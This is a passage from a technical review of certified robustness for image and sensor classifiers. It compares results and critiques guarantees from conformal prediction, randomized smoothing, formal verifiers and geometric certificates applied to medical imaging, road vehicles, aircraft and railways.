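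The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, and an unlucky set gives less than 90%. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which applies the method to control systems, uses a stricter threshold that works for all but a share δ of calibration sets. It replaces the allowed error rate α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same correction as in Hoeffding's bound. For 1,000 X-rays, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 939th. With fewer than 150 X-rays, the corrected rate is negative and no threshold meets the requirement.

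### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation needed for smoothing with ProxC, a method related to conformal prediction. ProxC replaces most of the voting with a quick test that approves a prediction if the network's score on one noisy copy of the image is above a threshold. It guarantees that at most 5% of future images are both approved and given a changed label by an attacker.

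The threshold is set by running the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. It is the lowest value at which the quick test rarely approves images that fail the full certificate, since only those images can lead to a false approval. Because an attacker can also influence the quick test, the calibration has to meet a target stricter than 5%. For noise σ and radius r, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14 it is 2.7%, which allows at most 12 approvals of images that fail the full certificate among 500 calibration images.

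The target tightens quickly as the radius grows. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Radius | Correct and certified, full vote | Correct and approved, ProxC | Calibration target | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.7% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.4% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | 0.08% | none |

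At radius 0.75 the method approves nothing, because its formula always adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, and one in 501 is about 0.2%, which is above the target.

At radius 0.14, ProxC needs 51 passes through the network instead of 2,000. Fifty passes choose the label and one certifies it. In a second mode, the program runs the full certificate on every image that the quick test rejects. This mode certified 72.4% of images, about as many as the full vote, with an average of 829 passes per image.

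The guarantee for Park and colleagues' surrogate holds only for unaltered images drawn from the calibration population. ProxC's guarantee also holds when an attacker alters the image within the ball, provided the original came from that population and the attacker can't predict the fresh noise. But its 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images. At radius 0.14 the quick test approves only 56% of images, so as many as 9% of the approvals could be false. The measured rate for a vision transformer at radius 0 was 5.79%, which can exceed the limit because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

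### One patient, one journey

Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the false-approval rate can exceed 5% in rare classes. All guarantees that hold only on average have this problem. If 4% of a hospital's patients have a rare lung disease, a conformal method with 95% coverage can leave out the true diagnosis for every one of them and still meet its guarantee.

A hospital can calibrate and test a classifier separately for each group of patients, but then every group needs enough cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one group is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. If the 95% confidence has to cover ten groups together, each group needs about 530. A hospital that sees a disease five times a year would need 60 years to collect even 300 cases. The groups also can't be narrowed to a single patient, because no other patient has exactly the same X-ray.

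A pointwise certificate applies to the individual patient. Its proof makes no assumption about a population, so it holds however common the disease is and however unusual the scanner. But it guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. A guarantee of correctness has to come from cases with known answers, so it holds only on average, for patients like those in the test.

For a car passenger, the journey is the unit that matters. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of signs and each journey passes 200 signs, which gives an average of two misreadings per journey. There could be two on every journey, or fog could make the classifier misread every sign on one journey in a hundred and none on the others. The error rate per sign is the same in both cases, but the share of journeys with a misreading is 100% in the first and 1% in the second. To guarantee that at most 1% of journeys have a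 misreading, however the errors cluster, the rate per sign has to be below one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 60,000 independent signs without a misreading. A manufacturer could instead test whole journeys, and 300 without a misreading, drawn at random from those its customers will make, would support the same claim.

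## What has been certified on medical classifiers?

Researchers have certified medical networks mainly by using verifiers to produce exact proofs for tiny networks on thumbnail images, and randomized smoothing to produce statistical guarantees for larger networks on images of more realistic size. None of the studies below certifies a device in clinical use, although Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, noted that regulators were already approving image-analysis models.

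### Exact proofs on thumbnail images

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used 28-by-28-pixel images from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images. They trained small networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (about 83% accuracy) and to sort skin lesions into seven classes (about 70% accuracy). The simplest network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. For each combination of network and perturbation set, they ran two verifiers on 20 correctly classified images.

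α,β-CROWN, the competition winner described earlier, settled 317 of the 320 questions, with 206 proofs and 111 counterexamples. The other verifier, Marabou, had two minutes per question and left 71 open. The two never contradicted each other. (The paper's overall totals differ from these counts by up to 15 runs.)

Some of the perturbation sets were ℓ∞ balls with radii from 1/255 to 5/255. The others were brightness shifts, which add the same amount (up to 5/255 or 10/255) to every pixel and imitate differences in exposure between scanners. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose worse failures. For one pneumonia network, the verifiers reported 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and one under ℓ∞ changes.

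That comparison is misleading because the brightness shifts were mostly larger. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 5/255 includes a brightness shift of 5/255, so at equal size every brightness counterexample is also an ℓ∞ counterexample. Because a brightness shift is a single number, a verifier only has to follow the network's output along one line of inputs, and it may be able to prove stability for shifts much larger than the radius of any ℓ∞ ball it can verify.

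These networks are far from clinical use. Their input images have 784 pixels, whereas a clinical X-ray has millions. The samples are also small, so even 20 proofs out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

### Smoothing larger images

Laousy and colleagues certified segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as lung, heart or background. Their program adds noise to the image, removes most of it with a diffusion model trained on everyday pictures, and then runs an ordinary segmentation network. It repeats this 100 times and takes a separate vote for each pixel, correcting for the large number of votes. A pixel's label is certified if the votes are strong enough evidence that the winning label's true share exceeds 75%. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ.

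They measured the results by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. For their best network on 512 by 512 chest X-rays, the scores were:

| Structure | No noise, no certificate | ℓ2 radius 0.17 | ℓ2 radius 0.34 | ℓ2 radius 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
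| Clavicles | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The guarantee fails first for the thin clavicles. Laousy and colleagues suspect that denoising erases fine detail, which would also be a problem for small lesions. Skin lesions, which fill more of the picture, still scored 0.77 at radius 0.67. Even that radius is small, since spreading it evenly over a greyscale image of this size changes each pixel by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

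This study used networks more like those in clinical use than any other study here, because its method works with an existing segmentation network. But the X-ray collection in the table has only 247 images, about 50 of them for testing.

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) certifies vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible diagnosis. These models do badly on noisy images, and retraining them takes a lot of data and computation. *PromptSmooth* instead tunes only the texts, using 16 labelled images per class. On 224 by 224 pixel images of nine types of colon tissue, it achieved a certified robust accuracy of 52.2% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 26.4% at radius 1.0.

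The paper's headline figure is much higher, at 74.8% for radius 0.5, but the smoothing theorem supports only the 52.2%. To reach 74.8%, the program tunes the texts again for each test image, so that the model becomes as confident as possible across 100 noisy copies. This breaks the proof, because the theorem compares the votes of one fixed classifier on two nearby images. The attacked image would get its own tuning and therefore its own classifier, and votes on the original image prove nothing about that classifier.

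Some of the other results are stable but useless. On a pneumonia dataset with three classes, a variant that tunes the texts only on the test image had an accuracy of 33.4% at radius 0.5, whether or not a certificate was required. On a COVID-19 dataset with two classes, its accuracy was 50.0% with a certificate required and 50.2% without. If the classes are about equally common, a program that gives every patient the same diagnosis would do just as well.

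### The newer claims

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for a modified ResNet-50 that combines Lipschitz-bounded layers with random noise inside the network. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified robust accuracy was 61.9% for both chest X-rays and skin lesions. At a radius of 1.0, it was 41.4% for chest X-rays, 38.5% for skin lesions, 41.5% for photographs of the retina and 36.9% for colon tissue.

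Someone should recompute these results before anyone relies on them. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, smoothing can't certify a radius above 3.81σ, which is 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Yet the paper reports that ordinary smoothing at this noise level certifies 10.5% of skin lesions and 15.7% of chest X-rays at radius 1.0.

Each block of the network can double a change in its input, so ten blocks in a row can magnify it 1,024 times. Dhar and colleagues bring the whole network's Lipschitz constant back to 2 by scaling down the final scores, but this also shrinks the margins. By their formula, a radius of 1.0 requires a margin of 4 after the scaling, which few images are likely to have.

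Medical AI has moved towards models that answer written questions about scans. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trained such models to resist attacks and added smoothing when they were used. The data had almost 89,000 image-question pairs from eight kinds of imaging. Accuracy under attack was 84.45%, compared with about 25% after standard training. This accuracy doesn't measure how many answers have a certificate.

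Tumlin and colleagues use their tool's sampling mode for large networks that segment lung X-rays. When they tested the same method on an object detector, they drew 9,230 perturbed inputs for each property. The resulting guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and covers at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution. An attacker could search for a harmful change in the remaining 0.1% instead of drawing at random.

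### Patient records and portable devices

Patient records need a different perturbation set because they mix measurements with yes-or-no entries. Tumlin and colleagues certified two small networks on census data, which has a similar form. They proved that changing a sensitive attribute such as sex could not change the prediction for 87% to 89% of people. When the other entries could also vary by 0.05, the share fell to about 70%, and at 0.10 it was 22% for one network and 27% for the other. A hospital could test a risk score in the same way. The verification tool can also analyse networks that read time series of varying length, such as ECG recordings.

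In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) studied a classifier closer to use in a real device, but they tested its robustness with attacks instead of certifying it. They compressed a malaria classifier to 28 megabytes for portable microscopes by rounding its 32-bit numbers to 8 bits. The compressed network classified 97.90% of blood-cell images correctly. It withstood a one-step attack, but a multi-step attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

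A certificate for a 32-bit network doesn't cover its compressed 8-bit version, which computes a slightly different function. Tumlin and colleagues can verify a network for a range of weights at once. They proved that rounding errors of 8-bit size in one layer of a digit classifier could not change 69 of 100 predictions. Their analysis doesn't yet model the 8-bit arithmetic itself.

### CalCErt: certifying the confidence

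A doctor may act differently on "pneumonia, 95%" than on "pneumonia, 55%". Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) therefore tried in *CalCErt* to certify a classifier's confidence instead of its label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration, researchers sort cases into bins by confidence. A bin's miscalibration is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy.

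For perturbations of ℓ2 size up to R, CalCErt gives this bound for each bin:

miscalibration under perturbation ≤ measured miscalibration + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + LR.

Here m is the number of cases in the bin, α is 0.05, and L is meant to limit how fast the confidence can change. The bound applies only to cases whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges to stay inside it. Suppose a bin has 200 X-rays, with an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 82%. The measured miscalibration is 0.04 and the second term is 0.096. If L is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the last term is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.19.

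Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound at R = 0.1 on 11 MedMNIST tasks, using three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18, under random noise and four attacks. They computed the bound on one part of the data and checked it on another. Where the two parts matched, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, while two simpler methods succeeded in less than half. In three organ-scan tasks, where the test images differed from the training images, the bound held in only 23% to 57% of bins for ResNet-18 and at most 93% for the transformers.

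A loose bound can easily achieve high coverage. For example, a bound of 1 would hold in every bin. CalCErt's bounds were typically 0.3 to 0.6 away from the true miscalibration. If the bound for a bin is 0.45, a doctor who reads "90% confident" learns only that such diagnoses are right at least 45% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the derivation does not prove the bound. Fillioux and colleagues set L to the largest gradient norm among the cases in the bin, measured at the unperturbed images, which they describe in a footnote as a first-order approximation. As shown earlier, the gradient at one point can be smaller than the gradients nearby, especially for confidence, which flattens out near 100%.

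A two-class network that is 99% confident has a margin of 4.6 under the usual formula. If its margin can fall by 100 per unit of distance, which is less steep than the earlier ResNet-56 example, the gradient of the confidence is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. For a perturbation of size 0.1, CalCErt therefore allows the confidence to move by about 0.1. But that perturbation can lower the margin by 10, to −5.4, which makes the network 99.6% confident in the opposite diagnosis.

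The second term fails because Fillioux and colleagues use Hoeffding's bound, which covers only sampling error, to limit how far an attack can move the accuracy. In the bin of 200 X-rays, an attacker who can flip every correct diagnosis lowers the accuracy from 82% to zero, but the term allows a change of only 9.6 percentage points. The term should also shrink as bins get larger, from 0.43 for ten cases to 0.04 for 1,000, but they used a single value for all bins because some had too few cases.

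The results are consistent with these gaps. At α = 0.05, a valid bound should hold at least 95% of the time, but under some attacks the tested bound held in only 90% or 91% of bins. A stronger attack could lower these percentages further.

The accuracy term could be repaired by adding the share of cases in the bin that have no certified label, since accuracy can change only where a label changes. The last term would need a proven Lipschitz constant. Until both terms are fixed, CalCErt is a useful estimate of how calibration holds up under known attacks, but it is not a certificate.

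### Likely disturbances or the worst one

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that worst-case measures suit medicine poorly because hospitals may see far more blurred images than attacked ones. They measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. If a network is right on 98% of the perturbed versions of an image, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 0.98, while a worst-case test counts the image as a failure. A hospital can plan for a 2% residual risk, for instance by repeating doubtful scans.

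ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 were tested on images of nine types of colon tissue. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its average probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%. These tests involve no attacker, and a visible blur usually changes an image by much more than the ℓ2 radii of 0.5 to 1.0 in the smoothing studies.

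The probability depends on the chosen distribution. ResNet-18 will be right about 88% of the time if 5% of a laboratory's images have motion blur like that in the test and the rest are clean, but only about 65% of the time if half are blurred. The laboratory has to find out what share of its images are blurred, and a new microscope can change that share.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao cite a more cautious version that searches for an unfavourable distribution instead of assuming one. If the distribution can be anything within the norm ball, this version reduces to the worst case, because the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on a single harmful image and the probability is 0 whenever such an image exists. It is therefore informative only if someone restricts the distributions, and that restriction needs evidence from real scanners.

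The probability is the more useful of the two measures for blur and exposure, where hospitals can collect examples, but it offers little assurance against deliberate tampering because an attacker chooses the perturbation.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Attacks can cause both false negatives and false positives. Hasan and colleagues cite work in which small changes made diseased scans look normal, and other work in which attacks on lung X-rays risked false positives. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan, but certified robust accuracy weights the two errors equally.

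Suppose two classifiers screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are sick, and a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The last column shows the total cost if every case without a correct, certified prediction goes wrong:

| Classifier | Sick patients certified | Healthy patients certified | Certified robust accuracy | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 765 of 950 | 81% | 285 |
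| B | 10 of 50 | 800 of 950 | 81% | 950 |

A and B have the same certified robust accuracy, but B's worst case is more than three times as costly. The headline figures in the smoothing studies above are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether a classifier is more like A or B.

Developers can shift the protection towards sick patients. In ordinary smoothing with two classes, "pneumonia" needs more than half of the votes, but a hospital could lower this threshold to 20%. The certified radius for a patient flagged for pneumonia is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.2)), where p is the lower bound on the share of votes for pneumonia. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius grows from 0.82 to 1.24. For a healthy patient with at most 5% of votes for pneumonia, it shrinks from 0.82 to 0.40. The two radii still add up to 1.64, so the gain for one patient equals the loss for the other. The lower threshold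 also causes more false alarms on unaltered images.

With more than two classes, a standard certificate can be stricter than a doctor needs, because it treats every change of label as a failure. Suppose the proven vote shares for a skin lesion are 60% for melanoma and 95% for melanoma and another skin cancer combined. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius for "melanoma" is 0.13. If both diagnoses lead to a biopsy, the program can merge them into one "cancer" class before certifying, which raises the radius to 0.82.

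## What has been certified on classifiers for roads, railways and aircraft?

The most complete proofs in transport are for small neural networks used on aircraft that take only a few numbers as input. For networks that read camera images, most proofs each cover a single image and small changes to it, and robustness to the most realistic disturbances has been certified only in a simulator.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

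ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have tested verifiers on its 45 networks since 2017. Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

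Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the 2025 competition, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The time limit was 116 seconds per combination. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

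These proofs establish more than a robustness certificate does. Each covers a whole region of flight situations, not just the neighbourhood of one recorded case. It can also show that the network's advice is acceptable, because engineers can specify what the network should do at a given distance and speed. There is no comparable way to define a stop sign in pixel values, so a proof about images usually starts from one image and shows only that small changes to it don't change the classification.

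Having few inputs also keeps the search manageable. Splitting each of the five ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. A verifier can bound the network's output on each box and split any box that remains undecided. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values, and splitting each range in two gives a number of boxes with 813 digits.

### From a few numbers to camera images

The same competition included other problems related to transport. These are the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

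| Task | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Judging the distance to a car ahead | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| An image network from Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

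Factors other than the number of inputs can also make a proof difficult. The same verifier has proved properties of the 138-million-parameter image network mentioned earlier, which has about 150,000 inputs.

The taxiing and car-distance tasks involve camera images but have only four or five inputs, because the developers put an image generator in front of the network. For the taxiing aircraft, the inputs are its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that control the surroundings. The generator turns these into a camera image, which the controller uses to steer. The verifier treats the generator and controller as a single network, so it can prove a property for a range of positions. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include those of a real taxiway under snow.

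The traffic-sign networks are binary, meaning most of their weights are 1 or −1. This makes them small enough for the limited computers in cars. The developers chose three images for each of three networks and asked whether the label stayed the same when every pixel value could change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The verifier had 480 seconds per question.

The competition's results list 95.6% of these problems as solved, but all 43 solutions are counterexamples, so the high rate is not evidence of robustness. A counterexample at a small radius is also one at every larger radius. Only two problems stayed open, so at least seven of the nine images had a counterexample that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step.

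A likely reason is that these networks round many internal values to 1 or −1, depending on their sign. A tiny change to the image can therefore flip many values near zero at once. The networks had this problem despite high accuracy on German signs, of which the best of the three classified 96.45% correctly. It classified only 81.50% of Chinese signs correctly.

### Street scenes in a tenth of a second

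A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit can be certified without a search. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses this approach on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

Each pixel's label has its own certified ℓ2 radius, calculated from its margin. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget ε for the whole image, so the squared radii of all the pixels whose labels change can add up to at most ε². The program sorts the pixels by radius and, starting with the smallest, counts how many fit within the ε² limit.

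Suppose the five weakest pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and ε is 0.1. The squares of the first four radii add up to 0.0086, which is within the limit of ε² = 0.01, but the fifth would raise the sum to 0.0135. An attacker can therefore change at most four labels. A pixel that is already wrong has a radius of zero and always counts.

On images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the results were:

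| ℓ2 radius | Method | Pixels certified correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | about 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1 | Randomized smoothing | 83.1% | 62 seconds |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | about 0.1 seconds |
| 0.17 | Randomized smoothing | 84.8% | 63 seconds |

Smoothing certifies more pixels, especially at the larger radius, but it takes more than a minute. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 850 metres in that time, compared with 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

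The perturbation set includes only tiny changes, far smaller than those caused by rain or low sun. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 can move one colour value by 25 steps or, if spread evenly over the whole image, move each value by about one seventieth of a step.

The average over pixels also doesn't show whether the most important objects are certified. About 190,000 pixels per image are not certified correct at radius 0.1, and a distant pedestrian might fill only a thousand, so the uncertified pixels could include every pedestrian in the scene. The program can run the same count on the pixels of one class, which is the figure a car maker would need.

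### Certifying a rotation

A sign on a bent pole appears rotated in the picture. A norm ball describes this change poorly, because a small rotation can turn a pixel at the edge of a letter from black to white, and an ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that change contains every possible image. But the rotation depends only on the angle, so a verifier can check a range of angles instead.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It bounds each pixel's brightness between two straight lines that depend on the rotation angle. Suppose a sign may turn by an angle θ of 0° to 4°, and consider one pixel about 29 pixels from the centre.

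1. **Trace the pixel back.** The program turns the pixel's position back by θ to find where its brightness comes from. That point usually falls between pixels of the original image, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. Here the point moves half a pixel per degree. Suppose it passes original pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The brightness then rises from 0.2 at 0° to 0.8 at 2° and falls to 0.4 at 4°.
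2. **Draw two lines.** The program computes the brightness at a few angles. At 0°, 1°, 3° and 4° it is 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The closest line below these four values is 0.2 + 0.05θ, and the closest line above them is 0.45 + 0.05θ.
3. **Correct the lines.** The upper line is wrong between the samples, because at 2° it gives 0.55 and the true brightness is 0.8. To correct it, the program uses a Lipschitz bound. The gap between the brightness and the line changes by at most 0.25 per degree. The program cuts the range into four parts of 1° and finds that the brightness exceeds the line by at most 0.125 at their midpoints. Within half a degree of a midpoint, the excess can grow by at most another 0.125. Raising the line by 0.25 therefore makes it valid at every angle. The lower line needs no correction.
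4. **Run the verifier.** The program does this for every pixel and passes the lines to a verifier that uses linear bound propagation.

The pixel's brightness now provably lies between 0.2 + 0.05θ and 0.7 + 0.05θ. That band is wide, but splitting the range of angles narrows it. From 0° to 2°, the brightness is exactly 0.2 + 0.3θ, so the upper and lower bounds coincide.

Scaling and translation change only the first step. For scaling, the program divides the pixel's position by the scale factor, and for translation it subtracts the shift. A shift has a horizontal and a vertical part, so the bounds are planes instead of lines. Combining transformations is harder because the number of cases multiplies. Twenty intervals for the angle, twenty for the scale and ten for each direction of shift make 40,000 cases per image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*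 (2023) addresses this combination for standard ImageNet classifiers.

### Results, and the missing runway

An older tool, DeepG, produces the same kind of lines but solves a separate optimization problem for each pixel. Super-DeepG replaces this with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The network classified 98 of 100 test images of handwritten digits correctly, and both tools certified all 98 for rotations of up to 30° either way. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4.

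Splitting the range was essential to that result. With intervals of 6° instead of 1°, Super-DeepG certified only 86 images.

On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly and Super-DeepG certified 65, taking 1.9 seconds per image. On TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The developers had not trained the TinyImageNet network to withstand rotation.

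*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster verifier, which encloses each pixel in an interval that does not depend on the angle. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it never certified more than 23% of images, even with angle intervals of two millionths of a degree. On networks trained for this verifier, the two tools performed about equally well. Yang and colleagues also used their verifier on an autonomous-driving network, and they describe this as the first geometric verification of its kind.

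Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to verify networks that find the runway as an aircraft lands. Their experiments with Super-DeepG do not include a runway, so the results are not evidence about landing systems. A runway detector outputs a location instead of a class, and they say their next step is to extend the method to such detectors. The view of the runway also changes in perspective as the aircraft descends, and rotating, scaling and translating a flat picture can only approximate that change.

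### Camera and lidar together

Many automated cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that use both. In their perturbation sets, the car in front turns by up to 30° either way, or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres.

One study used a variant of randomized smoothing that adds noise to the image and the point cloud, then takes the median of the detector's outputs. A simulator renders the scene at angles 0.1° apart, and the detector runs on 1,000 noisy copies at each angle. Covering the full 60° range takes 600,000 runs per scene.

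The proof then has to cover the angles between the rendered ones. Suppose that the image at any such angle differs from the image at the nearest rendered angle by at most 0.1, and the point cloud by at most 0.075. Suppose also that the noise is 0.25 for both. Dividing the differences by the noise gives 0.4 and 0.3, which combine to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The median confidence at the angle in between is then at least the Φ(−0.5) quantile at the rendered angle, which is the 31st percentile. If the 31st percentile is above 0.8 at every rendered angle, the detector reports the car with a confidence above 0.8 at every angle in the range.

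The limits of 0.1 and 0.075 depend on the assumption that nothing unusual happens between neighbouring angles. Huang and colleagues checked this in experiments but did not prove it. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, below the 99.9% common for smoothed image classifiers.

The tests covered four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "located" means that the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined volume.

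| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the version published in 2025, Huang, Chu and colleagues report certified detection in all scenes and certified location in 53.2% of them. The table shows that these figures come from different detectors. For CLOCs, the share of scenes with both guarantees could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

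Using two sensors did not ensure robustness. Every detector found the car in every unaltered scene, yet FocalsConv had no certified detections when the distance could vary by the full five metres. A loose bound does not explain this, because when Huang and colleagues tested distances between 10 and 13 metres directly, FocalsConv's confidence fell below 0.8 at some distance in every scene. The car ahead can cause such a drop by braking, without any attacker.

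The method needs a simulator that can redraw the scene at any angle, so it can test a detector before sale but cannot certify scenes captured on the road. The images were also only 64 by 87 pixels.

### Railways

Robustness certificates for railway signals and obstacles are hard to find. One of the researchers who produced the Cityscapes certificates works for the French railway company SNCF, but the tests used street scenes, photographs of pets and medical images.

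Some railway researchers check a network's outputs instead of proving anything about the network. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a monitor that checks sign detections while the train is running. The paper uses "certificate" in a different sense, to mean evidence for one detection that a simpler program can check, for example that the object has the shape prescribed for that sign. Such a check can catch a confident mistake, which a robustness certificate cannot. But it works only for objects with a formal definition, which excludes obstacles such as fallen trees. The study leaves obstacles to future work.

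*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) combines such a monitor with a safety shield, a formal model that checks the driving decisions. The perception network processes real images during the simulation, so the network's actual mistakes reach the shield. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) instead assesses the risk of a whole obstacle-detection system for driverless trains.

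### Many frames, one decision

A vehicle rarely acts on a single image, so tracking a sign across frames can make up for missing certificates in some of them. For example, a car might read a sign in five successive frames and accept the majority label. If three of the frames have a certificate for the correct label, an attacker who stays within the certified radius in those three frames can't change the decision, even if the car misreads the other two.

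The benefit of voting across five frames depends on whether the errors are independent. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is 0.9%. But a sticker on the sign or dirt on the lens affects every frame. If such a cause produces errors in all five frames in 10% of cases, the majority vote is also wrong in 10% of cases, which is no better than using a single frame.

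A verifier can cover lasting disturbances by treating a whole video clip as one input. The tool that Tumlin and colleagues describe does this and allows a change of up to ε in every frame. But the clip is still fixed in advance. On the road, a misread sign changes how the car drives, which changes what the camera records next, so the later frames of the clip no longer match what the classifier would receive. Proofs about ACAS Xu have the same gap, because proving that each instruction is acceptable at one moment does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other.

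Other sensors and a fallback can protect the vehicle when the classifier fails. For instance, a train could brake whenever a frame has no certificate. But at ten frames per second, even if only 1% of frames were uncertified, the train would brake every ten seconds on average. The designers would have to make it wait for several uncertified frames in a row before braking, and then show that it can still stop in time.

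A proof that a vehicle stays safe over time has to account for its motion. The usual method is to define a set of safe states and prove that each one leads only to another state in the set, so the vehicle never leaves it, no matter how many steps it takes. The 2025 competition had twelve problems of this kind, based on standard control tasks, and α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. The networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers described the entire state of the system, without a camera.

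## Where do the assumptions of smoothness and bounded perturbation fail?

The certificates in the previous sections all assume that a disturbance stays inside a stated set, and many of the bounds also assume that the classifier's scores change gradually with its input. Medical records, scanners and road cameras can violate both assumptions.

### Kinks and jumps

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so there is no finite limit β on how fast it can change, and only the Lipschitz bound applies. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) shows that these jumps have a maximum size in networks with one hidden layer. Kinks in different places can't cancel each other, so if the network has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient changes by at most 2L at any kink.

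A jump in the score itself is worse, because the score then has no finite Lipschitz constant either. Networks that round their internal values have such jumps, including the binary traffic-sign classifiers and the compressed malaria classifier described earlier. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant even without rounding.

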